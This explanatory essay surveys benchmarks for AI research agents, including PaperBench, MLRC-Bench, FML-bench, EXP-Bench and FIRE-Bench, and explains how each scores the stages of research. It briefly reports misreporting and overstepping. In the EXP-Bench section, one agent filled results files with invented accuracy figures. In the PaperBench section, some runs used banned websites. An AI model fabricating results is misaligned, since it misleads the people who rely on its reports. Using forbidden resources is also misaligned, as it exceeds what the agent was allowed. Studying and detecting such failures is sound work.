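In 2025, the best agent closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human, counting the best of eight attempts at each task. Much of that average comes from one task, rainfall prediction. Without it, the agent's average over the other six tasks would be 3.7%. On five of the seven tasks, it closed less than 6% of the gap.

Many of the difficulties were practical. In the Gemini agent's runs, 11.5% of steps failed because it called a tool with the wrong arguments, and it fixed only 17.2% of the errors that came up when it ran code. GPT-4o labelled what the agent was doing at each step, and classed very few steps as analysing the problem or coming up with ideas. The agent moved quickly from reading files to writing code, then spent much of its time debugging. Later changes tended to make the agents' code longer and slower without a matching gain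 in performance.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent cases in which agents beat human experts on tasks with a fixed metric, including speeding up the training of GPT-2-level models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Agents can evidently find better methods for some given goals, and the 9.3% figure doesn't show how well current agents would do on MLRC-Bench.

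However, a high score from a current model would be harder to interpret. Most academic competitions require the top teams to submit reports on their solutions, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include reports from competitions that ended by 2024. The designers expected some protection because the winning code is often unpublished, and they plan to replace old competitions with new ones. But even without code, a report can reveal the winning idea, which the agent is supposed to find itself.

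### Giving the agent a human idea

MLRC-Bench includes an experiment that separates ideation from the rest of the work. Agents using GPT-4o attempted the tasks with their own ideas, with ideas from a second AI system that used OpenAI's o1 to search the literature for promising directions, or with ideas taken from leading papers and the reports of top human entrants. If finding ideas were the main obstacle, the human ideas should have raised the scores.

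GPT-4o averaged 5.4 with its own ideas, 7.1 with ideas from another AI system, and 3.5 with human ideas. The MLRC-Bench paper concludes that agents have trouble implementing good ideas as well as producing them.

Two large changes partly cancel out in the averages. With human ideas, GPT-4o's score for rainfall fell from 47.5 to 12.3, while its score for machine unlearning rose from −18.0 to 6.8. Scores on the other five tasks changed by three points or less. GPT-4o already had a workable approach to rainfall and apparently did worse when it tried to follow someone else's, whereas on unlearning the human idea replaced an approach that had damaged the model. With only seven tasks, a difference of 1.9 points in the average is weak evidence about whether human ideas help.

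For a given number of attempts, however, the estimated chance of at least one success was higher with human ideas than with AI-generated ones. An attempt counted as successful if it closed at least 5% of the gap. The two findings are compatible if a good idea makes a modest success more likely without improving the best result. It made no significant difference whether the agent tried one idea eight times, two ideas four times each, or four ideas twice each.

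Giving the agent an idea changes the mark for method ideation from exercised to supplied, and the difference between scores with and without it gives some information about that stage. Few benchmarks make this comparison, though any suite with known good solutions could. GPT-4o was too weak at engineering for the result to be clear. The experiment would be more informative with a current agent, which could probably implement most of the ideas it was given.

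### Does an LLM judge recognise a useful idea?

MLRC-Bench also tests whether an LLM judge can grade ideas directly. It has o1 summarise the idea behind each agent's code and then rate it from 1 to 5 for validity, clarity, rigour, generality and innovativeness. The paper then compares these ratings with the measured results using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated.

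Solutions that o1 rated as more innovative were no more likely to work (the correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06). Even solutions that did worse than the baseline tended to get favourable ratings from o1. Hiding the code from o1 made little difference.

MLRC-Bench presents this as a warning against relying on LLM judges to measure research ability. The result does show that o1's ratings can't replace an experiment, but not that o1 was wrong about which ideas were new. New ideas often fail, so even a perfect judge of novelty might find no correlation with performance. Testing o1's novelty ratings would require comparing them with ratings from experts in the field. Most of these solutions also achieved little, so there were few successful new ideas for o1 to recognise.

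### FML-bench: only the next idea varies

When one agent beats another on RE-Bench or MLRC-Bench, it may have had better ideas, or its scaffold may have been better at editing files. The 2026 version of FML-bench, by Zou and colleagues, removes that ambiguity by giving all agents the same code editor and the same system for running experiments.

Its eighteen tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and causality. Each task starts with an established method and its published code, and the agent has to improve on the method. In every round, the agent studies the earlier results and proposes a change. The shared editor, which makes a single call to a language model, writes the change into the code, and the shared system runs the experiment and reports the result on validation data. After 100 rounds, the version with the best validation result gets one run on a hidden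 test set. All six agents in the study use GPT-5.4, so they differ only in how they decide what to try next.

The score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the difference between the metric's best and worst possible values. For accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, an increase from 0.70 to 0.80 scores 0.10. Results below the baseline count as 0, so one very bad result can't lower an agent's average the way it did for Claude on MLRC-Bench. The calculation includes no human entry, so the score can't measure how close an agent comes to expert performance.

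The simplest strategy did almost as well as the most elaborate one. Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation result improves, averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of possible changes in four stages and keeps a journal, averaged 0.193. The other four agents did clearly worse, and the one with the best theoretical grounding came last.

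Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes to the code often brought gains, and it got stuck where most changes failed. Strategies that keep several lines of work open tended to do better on the harder tasks. To test this explanation, Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores more widely once progress stops. It beat the other six agents, but the researchers designed it after seeing how those agents behaved on the same benchmark, so the result is only preliminary support for the explanation.

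FML-bench found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final score. Agents did better when they improved early and when they moved far from the baseline in a consistent direction. Audran-Reiss and colleagues did find a link on MLE-bench, partly because an agent with varied drafts had alternatives if one failed. An agent that starts from working code and uses a shared editor needs these alternatives less. FML-bench also measures diversity differently, by how similar the code is over the whole run.

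### The marks for each stage

The marks below are an interpretation of how each suite works.

| Stage | RE-Bench | MLRC-Bench | FML-bench (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Method ideation | Exercised | Exercised, but supplied in the human-idea condition | Exercised |
| Experiment design | Exercised, most fully in the scaling-law task | Partly supplied | Partly supplied |
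| Implementation | Exercised | Exercised within one directory | Supplied through a shared editor |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised with a ready-made command | Supplied |
| Analysis | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised |
| Reporting | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Experiment design is the most debatable row. The MLRC-Bench paper's comparison table doesn't list RE-Bench or MLRC-Bench as testing this stage, because the paper defines it as choosing datasets, baselines and metrics. The broader definition used here also includes deciding which variants to compare and under what conditions. The agent makes those decisions, but within an evaluation that somebody else designed.

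FML-bench also reports twelve measurements of how an agent works, such as how early it first improves on the baseline. These describe the agent's search but don't grade any part of it, so they don't count as scoring a stage. The editor can misunderstand an instruction, but every agent uses the same one.

### A new idea or good tuning

Method ideation gets the same mark in all three columns, but an agent can improve a score without an idea that a researcher would call new. It might adjust the learning rate, train for longer within the limit, or copy a well-known technique that the baseline lacks. The scoring does not depend on whether the method is original.

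MLRC-Bench uses tasks on which tuning is meant to achieve little, so a large gain would be evidence of a better method. The human winners more than tripled the baseline's performance on five of the seven tasks, which gives this argument some support because tuning alone seems unlikely to produce gains that large.

The agents' successes fit the argument less well. They made notable gains on only two or three tasks. GPT-4o did best of all on rainfall, and the designers think this is probably because similar solutions, variants of the well-known image-processing network U-Net, are easy to find online. On the task about hidden triggers, the baseline did little better than guessing, so any sensible method would have beaten it. The MLRC-Bench paper defines its top level of performance, "superhuman", as beating the best human entry and showing creativity in doing so. No agent came near that level,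 and the score can show only whether an agent beat the best human entry, not whether it was creative.

FML-bench gives another reason for doubt, since it finds that an agent that makes small changes and keeps whatever helps can match a far more elaborate system, at least on tasks where small changes often help. The result of many such changes may be a new method or a well-tuned version of the old one.

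A fairer test would spend as many experiments on the baseline as on the new method. Suppose a baseline classifies 60% of images correctly and an agent reaches 66% after 100 experiments. If 100 experiments spent only on tuning the baseline bring it to 65%, the new method accounts for at most one point of the gain. Researchers can also remove the supposed idea from the finished system and leave everything else in place. If the score hardly drops, the idea wasn't responsible for the gain. Both checks take extra computing time, but neither requires anyone to judge originality. Someone would still have to compare the method with earlier work to find out whether it is new to the field.

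The distinction matters most when people use these scores to predict whether agents could continue a line of research after the easy improvements run out.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that improving a fixed metric step by step leaves out much of research, including choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. These suites do leave out deciding what evidence to use, because the metric is fixed in advance. They leave out choosing hypotheses only in part, because each change an agent tries on FML-bench is a small hypothesis about what is holding the method back, and the agent has to choose among many.

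## PaperBench: rebuilding a published result

PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate a published machine learning paper by writing the code itself and getting the same results. The agent has less to invent than in RE-Bench or MLRC-Bench, because the paper already describes a method that worked. But the grading is far more detailed and separates kinds of work that those suites combine in one score.

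### Twenty papers, new code and a fresh machine

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for special presentation. It excludes purely theoretical papers and those that needed several machines, closed-source models or new data from people. Each paper also had to describe its methods in enough detail for someone to rebuild the work. The researchers approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

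The agent receives the paper and an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors. It has to write all the code for the experiments in the main text, plus a script that runs them. It may browse the internet but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for banned sites and gave a score of zero to the ten runs that had used them.

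When the agent finishes, PaperBench copies the agent's submission to a fresh machine and runs the script there. The grader counts a result only if this rerun produces it, which helps distinguish real results from numbers the agent copied from the paper. The rerun also catches code that works only on the machine where the agent wrote it.

### A rubric in the form of a tree

PaperBench grades submissions with rubrics because no single metric can show whether someone has replicated a paper. Each rubric is a tree that starts with one broad requirement, that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. This requirement branches into narrower ones, which branch again until an expert who knows the paper could check each of the narrowest requirements, called leaves, in under 15 minutes. The twenty rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves each, and 8,316 in total. Each rubric took several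 weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

The grader marks each leaf as a pass or a fail. Each requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others in its branch, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. PaperBench repeats this calculation up the tree, and the score at the top is the submission's replication score.

Suppose the researcher who tested reading orders for small language models publishes her study, and an agent tries to replicate it. A rubric far smaller than a real one might have two branches, the sorting method with a weight of 1 and the comparison of reading orders with a weight of 3. The agent writes all the necessary code, but its script crashes on the fresh machine during the first training run.

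| Branch | Leaf | Kind of leaf | Weight in branch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting method | Code measures the difficulty of each text | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| Sorting method | Code sorts the texts from easy to hard | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| Comparison | Code trains the model on all three orders | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| Comparison | The script completes five runs for each order | Execution | 1 | Fail |
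| Comparison | Easy-first text gives no clear benefit | Result match | 2 | Fail |

The sorting method scores 100%. The comparison scores 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 25%. The replication score is (1 × 100% + 3 × 25%) / (1 + 3) = 43.75%. The agent passed three of the five leaves but failed the result match leaf. That leaf is worth 37.5% of the total, at least twice as much as any other.

Agents in OpenAI's tests didn't see the rubric, so they had to work out from the paper which experiments were most important. OpenAI warned them in the instructions that they might not have time for everything.

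### Separate grades for code, execution and results

PaperBench uses the three kinds of leaf shown in the example. A code development leaf checks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. An execution leaf checks whether the script ran that code, and a result match leaf checks whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper. Starace and colleagues added the first two kinds to give credit for partial progress, though replication itself means matching the results.

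PaperBench is therefore one of the few benchmarks that grade stages of research separately. The table shows totals of the leaf counts in the paper's appendix and three sets of scores from 2025. The o1 agent used a scaffold that didn't let it stop early, and the human scores cover only three papers.

| Kind of leaf | Leaves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 (44%) | 35.4% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
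| Execution | 4,076 (49%) | 1.8% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result match | 566 (7%) | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% |

The agents wrote a lot of plausible code, but they rarely got it to run to the end and reproduced almost none of the papers' findings. A single overall score would have hidden this gap. The human participants had the same weakness, but less severely.

Leaf counts are a poor measure of how much each stage affects the overall score. One paper, on neural networks that solve physical equations, has 1,815 of the execution leaves, but it counts no more than any other paper in the average. The score also depends on how the leaves are weighted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall while earning almost nothing on execution and results, which suggests that code development has more than half of the weight.

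The three grades also depend on one another. A script that crashes will fail both the execution and result match leaves, however good the code is. When a result doesn't match, the cause could be a bug, a run that was too short, or an original finding that was never reliable. Result match therefore tests implementation and execution together, while the other two grades make it easier to see where an attempt went wrong.

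### How far to trust the judge

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an LLM judge. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the relevant submission files, then decides whether the submission meets the requirement. Grading a submission cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, compared with the team's estimate of about $1,200 for an expert working 12 hours.

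PaperBench checked its judge by comparing its marks with those of human experts on attempts at five papers. The judge's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The judge disagreed with the experts on about one leaf in six.

That is probably good enough to rank agents whose scores are far apart. But the judge's F1 was 0.94 on result match leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code development leaves. This order makes sense, because comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct without running it. The agents of 2025 earned nearly all their points on code development, so their scores depended mostly on the judge's least reliable marks.

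### Agents and PhDs in 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0%, with each agent given up to 12 hours per paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. All the models except Claude often stopped early, either because they treated the work as finished or because they hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4%, but Claude fell to 16.1%. The scores therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

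PaperBench compared AI models with eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each paper, working part-time for up to four weeks, and the most successful attempt continued after the first week. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers.

The agent led at first, writing a lot of code in the first hour, but then improved very little. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook it after about a day. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since it uses the best of three human attempts at each paper and they were allowed to use AI assistants. Still, they scored only 41.4%, so the task is hard even for specialists. The papers' original code wouldn't score 100% either. Starace and colleagues found that it was often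 incomplete or had bugs, and it lacked the script that PaperBench requires.

All of these models are now old, and the results say little about current agents.

### The cheaper version and the scores of 2026

Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 on all twenty PaperBench papers cost about $8,000, before grading. They therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code development leaves. In this version, agents don't need a graphics processor, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

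In the invented example, the agent would score 100% on Code-Dev, because it passed all three code development leaves, compared with 43.75% on the full test. In the actual results, o1 also scored higher on Code-Dev (43.4%) than on the full test (24.4%). Its Code-Dev score was almost exactly what it earned on the code development leaves of the full test.

Code-Dev is cheap, but it predicts the full score poorly. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48. Squaring that gives 0.23, so differences in Code-Dev scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. The correlation is this weak even though the full test includes the same code development leaves. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough first indication.

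The difference matters because companies don't always make it obvious which version they used. In August 2026 Qwen, the Chinese developer of a family of open models, listed "PaperBench" scores of 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. According to a note under the results, these are Code-Dev scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Comparing them with the human score of 41.4% would wrongly suggest that agents now replicate papers twice as well as PhDs. The closest human figure is the 72.4% that people scored on code development leaves, though it comes from only three papers and a different judge.

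Scores on the full test are harder to find. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) used three of the papers in *AgentTime*, a study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time. They kept the rerun and graded all three kinds of leaf. Average scores were 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 35.1% for Fable 5.1 and 31.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scores 90.5 on one version and 31.8 on the other. Much of this gap may come from the test conditions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for between five minutes and 3.3 hours, whereas Qwen allowed up to 12 hours. They also stopped each rerun after four hours, a limit that six of the 19 they graded reached. Their averages are uncertain too, since only four of GPT-6 Astra's nine runs received a score. Current agents would probably do better than they did in these runs if they had 12 hours on all twenty papers,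 but we can't tell how much better from a Code-Dev score.

Contamination is also more likely than it was in 2025. The original code for almost all of the papers is online, and banning agents from visiting it doesn't help if the code was already in the model's training data. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this to affect the models they tested, but warned that it could inflate later scores.

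### PaperBenchX: the same test in other sciences

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., October 2026) extended the idea beyond machine learning, to fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and biology. Each of its 93 tasks concerns one key experiment from a published paper. The agent gets the paper, a specification of what to reproduce, and the simulation software that the field uses. As in PaperBench, the graders rerun the submission from a clean start and apply a hidden rubric. They use both automatic checks and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

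GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average rubric score of 59.1%. But it passed 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent managed a full reproduction.

PaperBenchX also grades modeling, execution and validation separately. Modeling covers the scientific set-up, such as a device's geometry and the assumptions behind a simulation. Execution covers running the simulation until its results are stable. Validation covers processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Ten agents averaged 62.7% on modeling, 61.8% on execution and 42.9% on validation.

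These agents had far less trouble with execution than the 2025 agents had on PaperBench, though the tasks and rubrics differ too much for a direct comparison. They had difficulty getting evidence for the claim. In one task, on a component that guides light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra received full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation, which can happen when a simulation runs perfectly but describes the wrong device. Even among attempts that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, only 17.4% counted as full reproductions. A full reproduction requires an agent to get nearly every step right, and small errors in the set-up may become visible only when someone compares the final numbers.

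CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, makes replication easier by supplying the paper's code, so the agent only has to get it running and answer questions about the results. That can still be difficult. On twelve tasks from a revised version, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 34.3% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.3% and Fable 5.1 in none.

### What the paper gives the agent

A published paper contains the output of nearly every stage of research except working code. The marks below are an interpretation of the three tests.

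| Stage | PaperBench | Code-Dev | PaperBenchX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Method ideation | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Experiment design | Supplied, with gaps | Supplied, with gaps | Supplied, with gaps that the rubric partly grades |
| Implementation | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| Execution | Scored | Absent | Scored |
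| Analysis | Mostly supplied | Supplied | Partly scored |
| Reporting | Absent, apart from a short guide to the code | Absent, apart from a short guide to the code | Absent |

The agent doesn't have to work out what its results mean, because it knows from the paper what the experiments should show. That knowledge also helps with debugging. If the paper reports an accuracy of 80% and the agent's code gives 50%, the agent knows that something is wrong. A researcher testing a new method would have to consider that the method might not work. FIRE-Bench, a later benchmark, removes this help by withholding the method and the findings. PaperBenchX gets "partly scored" for analysis because its agents must process raw simulation output and provide evidence that the claim holds, even though they know the claim in advance.

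The word "supplied" arguably underrates the task, because papers leave a lot out. An author may not mention how the data was cleaned, which settings the baseline used, or when training stopped. Someone rebuilding the experiment has to guess, test the guess and interpret any failure, which is experiment design and analysis on a small scale. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories, treats this as a skill that can be trained separately from coding. Its model, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5. The pair replicated research better than the larger model did alone, which suggests that replication takes more than writing code to a specification.

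Other evidence suggests that many gaps call for knowledge more than judgement. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a library of techniques and tested code, taken from related papers, that agents could consult while working on five PaperBench papers. With o3-mini in a scaffold made for replication, the library raised the average Code-Dev score from 42.3% to 53.2%. The score doubled from 23.2% to 46.5% on a paper about reducing toxic language, but fell slightly on another. Where the library helped, other researchers had often already written down the missing detail, so an agent could look it up instead of working it out.

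PaperBench also removes some of the gaps on purpose. Its designers chose papers that describe their methods well, and the addenda answer questions that came up while they were writing the rubrics with the papers' authors. This is fair to the agent, which would otherwise lose marks for failing to guess an arbitrary setting, but it leaves fewer of the occasions for judgement that the objection relies on. Without an addendum, an agent would have to decide which missing details could change the result and focus its experiments on those.

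The agent still has to decide which parts of the paper matter most and do those first, because it can't see the rubric's weights and may not have time for every experiment. Starace and colleagues report that all the agents they tested failed to plan for the limited time, although they could write sensible plans when they tried. PaperBench therefore requires some planning, but the rubric has no leaf for it, and a poor plan lowers the score in the same way as slow coding.

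## EXP-Bench and FIRE-Bench: designing an experiment for a given question

PaperBench gives the agent a paper that describes how the original researchers set up each experiment. EXP-Bench and FIRE-Bench also take their tasks from published papers, but they withhold the paper and give the agent a question that the paper answers. The agent has to design at least part of the experiment, run it and draw a conclusion, which the grader compares with the published one.

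### EXP-Bench: a question, a method and incomplete code

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns 51 papers from two leading machine learning conferences into 461 tasks. For each task, the agent receives a research question, a description of the method, and the paper's code with the scripts for that experiment removed. Language models did most of the extraction of tasks from the papers and their code. A person then checked the tasks, which took about 20 minutes per paper once the process was running smoothly.

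One task concerns HEAL, a system that lets several vehicles combine what their sensors detect. The question is whether detection stays accurate when the vehicles' estimates of their own positions are slightly wrong. The script for this test is missing, so the agent has to write one that adds errors to the positions and measures the effect on detection accuracy.

The instructions for this task already contain most of the design choices. They specify position errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres and the accuracy measures to use, and the grader's list of correct design choices contains the same values. The method description also includes an instruction to discuss how certain components "contribute to HEAL's robustness", which suggests that the answer to the question is yes. In the paper's other worked example, on speech recognition, the instructions specify the network's layers, the training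 method and the approximate length of training.

Researchers disagree about whether EXP-Bench tests experimental design. Kirgis and colleagues list design among the steps it assesses, whereas Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, lists it as a benchmark without study design. Both views are defensible, because EXP-Bench grades the design but gives the agent much of it.

### Why so few experiments are correct throughout

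The grader first checks the agent's logs for forbidden behaviour, such as opening the paper or inventing data. An LLM judge, o3-mini, then gives three marks. The design mark is the share of the reference design that the agent got right: what to vary, what to hold constant and what to measure. The implementation mark is the share of the required components that appear in the code. The conclusion mark depends on agreement with the paper's finding. To test execution, a program runs the agent's code on a clean system and checks whether it produces the expected outputs.

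The table shows average scores for the two best agents, which both used OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The execution scores cover only some of the runs because checking execution took a long time.

| What the grader checks | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Implementation | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Execution | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all fully correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
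| All of these, and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The last two rows are so low partly because an agent has to get every part of the same task right. If it got each of four parts right in 20% of tasks, independently of the others, it would get all four right in only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of tasks. These rows also give no partial credit, so a design that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90% for design but doesn't count as fully correct.

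Kon and colleagues also applied the requirements cumulatively to the runs they had tested for execution. The average score was 20.6% with the log check alone, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, 0.4% when implementation was added, and 0.2% when execution was added. These drops don't show which part is hardest, because few successes remained when the later requirements were applied.

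The joint score penalizes small mistakes heavily, but the separate scores can overstate how well an agent did. An agent can write a plausible conclusion without a valid experiment, and incorrect code may still run. On the HEAL task, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a script much like the original, then filled the results files with invented accuracy figures, which the log check detected.

### What went wrong in each phase

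Kon and colleagues sorted the agents' mistakes into types. Of the design failures, 16.1% involved incomplete or misclassified variables, as when an agent confused a variable the experiment should change with one it should hold constant. Missing essential components made up 39.7% of implementation failures. In execution, 29.4% of failures came from a badly configured software environment and 23.8% from errors in scripts and files. Among the faulty conclusions, 26.2% lacked required content and 19.7% misinterpreted the results.

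The percentages add up to about 100 within each phase, so they can't be compared between phases to conclude that missing code was more than twice as common as misclassified variables. The categories also differ in breadth. Leaving out some required variables accounts for another 19.8% of design failures, and leaving out all of them accounts for 13.1%. Together with misclassified variables, these make up almost half of all design failures.

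All seven combinations of model and scaffold had lower average marks for design than for implementation, even though the instructions could contain much of the design. The agents may have lost some design marks because of presentation, since they had to list their variables in the categories that the grader expected.

These models are long out of date, and newer EXP-Bench results are hard to separate from results on other tests. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reused 40 EXP-Bench tasks, but required only the design and let the agent consult a simulated researcher. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 51% on its 55 mathematics and computer science tasks, only 34 of which came from EXP-Bench.

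### FIRE-Bench: from a paper to a question

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) withhold the method as well as the findings. Their 30 main tasks come from studies of how language models behave, such as one on whether the order of the premises affects a model's reasoning. They chose studies that use public data and models and take no more than a day to run on modest hardware.

To make a task, GPT-5 Pro converts a paper into a "research-problem tree". The root is the paper's broadest question, and the branches are the narrower questions the researchers asked to answer it. Each leaf is a complete experiment (a dataset, a method and a metric) that produced a particular figure or table.

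Wang and colleagues pick the leaf behind one of the paper's main results and give the agent the question one level above it. An agent given the leaf would only have to carry out a finished design, as in a replication. The root would probably allow so many different experiments that the grader couldn't compare their conclusions with a single published result.

The task instructions still give the agent part of the design. For example, in a task on whether language models can correct their own mistakes, the instructions specify two models, three datasets and the accuracy measure, and allow 300 calls to each model. The agent decides what to compare, how to word the prompts, how many examples to use and which controls to include.

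### One task from start to finish

"Lost in the Middle" is a study of how well language models find information in long inputs. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

FIRE-Bench gives the agent the question of how a language model's accuracy depends on the position of the relevant information in its input. In one run, the agent gave GPT-3.5-turbo sets of 20 documents and tried the relevant document in each of the 20 positions, with 200 questions per position. Accuracy averaged 53.4% over the first five positions, 42.7% over five positions in the middle and 45.1% over the last five. The agent concluded that accuracy is highest when the relevant document is near the start, lowest when it is in the middle and slightly better again at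 the end.

The grader, GPT-5.2, splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and looks for matches. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. Suppose the paper makes three claims (accuracy is high at the start, high at the end and lowest in the middle), and an agent makes four, two of which match different claims in the paper. Its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

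F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57, or 57 on FIRE-Bench's scale.

This grading method may penalize agents for being cautious. In the run above, the difference between the middle and late positions was not statistically significant, so a cautious agent might have left out the recovery at the end. Yet Wang and colleagues count one conclusion from the same task as an analysis failure because it misses the slight recovery. They checked the automatic grading against human work and report an F1 of 0.89, but the appendix describes this as a check on how well the software splits text into claims, so it doesn't measure how reliably GPT-5.2 matches those claims.

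### Where the agents of 2025 fell short

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average F1, at 46.7. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9, and OpenHands scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Most of the experiments took place in August 2025.

Results varied widely between runs. On a task about whether models can tell they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

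Agents did best where the experiment followed fairly directly from the question. Codex scored 91.7 on the task from "Lost in the Middle". They did much worse where the answer depended on a careful control. One study tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of certain races. The researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added one racial label at a time, so that only the label differed. No agent averaged more than 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race.

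To find the causes of such failures, the researchers had a language model read the agent's log alongside the original paper and assign each error to a stage, then reviewed its classifications. All four agents made most of their errors in planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer in writing or running code.

### Did the main problem move from coding to planning?

Together, the two papers suggest that agents had trouble first with code and then, as models improved, with planning, though other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the change.

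| | EXP-Bench | FIRE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models tested | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Method | Described to the agent | Withheld |
| Code | Gaps in an existing research codebase | Written by the agent, mostly to query language models |
| Time limit | 40 minutes | None on the main tasks |
| Failure percentages | Separate for each phase | Shared across all stages |

EXP-Bench doesn't show that coding was the main problem, because its failure percentages can't be compared between phases and its design scores were lower than its implementation scores. FIRE-Bench's method of labelling errors favours planning errors. Under its instructions, any method that differs from the original counts as a planning error, and the language model that labels the errors must look for planning errors before analysis failures. If an agent chose a different but sound method and then misread its data, its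 failure could be labelled a planning error.

The kind of task also affects where agents fail. Wang and colleagues ran three of the four agents on ten further tasks in computer vision and neural network training. Average scores ranged from 13.3 to 30.2, and on the tasks that needed more computing, the main failures shifted from planning to implementation and execution. This shift happened without a change in models, so the difference between the two benchmarks is poor evidence of a trend over time.

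There is better evidence that agents were weak at design throughout 2025. They got low design marks on EXP-Bench, and their FIRE-Bench scores fell steadily as tasks got harder, with difficulty rated by how much design, control of confounders and analysis each task needed. The FIRE-Bench result doesn't depend on the error labels. Finding out whether the balance has since changed would require running old and new agents on the same tasks and labelling their errors in the same way.

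### InquiTree: proposing studies without running them

InquiTree, from June 2026, requires no coding. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into trees of subtopics, studies and results. The agent proposes a subtopic and describes a study, and the software compares each with those in the paper. If none is similar enough, the agent gets a hint, and the fourth hint reveals the answer. The software then supplies the study's result, and the agent decides what to do next.

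Cui reports how many subtopics each agent reached and how good its conclusions were, but doesn't score study design separately, so InquiTree can't show whether agents are weaker at planning or analysis. GPT-5 did best, though on average it reached only about 35% of a paper's subtopics.

In one experiment that bears on analysis, the software sometimes returned a false result, and Cui counted how often the agent asked to repeat the study. When the models had to judge the validity of the false results in isolation, many did about as well as guessing (50%). During the longer inquiry, the share they caught sometimes fell below that level, which Cui interprets as a loss of critical judgement.

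The comparison with a 50% guessing rate is shaky because that rate applies to yes-or-no questions. During the inquiry, the agent could choose among several next steps, and it asked for repeats far less often after true results than after false ones. An agent that questioned 40% of the false results and almost none of the true ones would do better than chance. The experiment does show that agents accepted many false results, which matters in research where nobody else checks the data.

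### The marks for each stage

These marks are an interpretation of the two machine learning benchmarks.

| Stage | EXP-Bench | FIRE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied |
| Method ideation | Supplied | Exercised, but partly supplied in some questions |
| Experiment design | Scored, but partly supplied | Exercised, with data and metric supplied |
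| Implementation | Scored | Exercised |
| Execution | Scored | Exercised |
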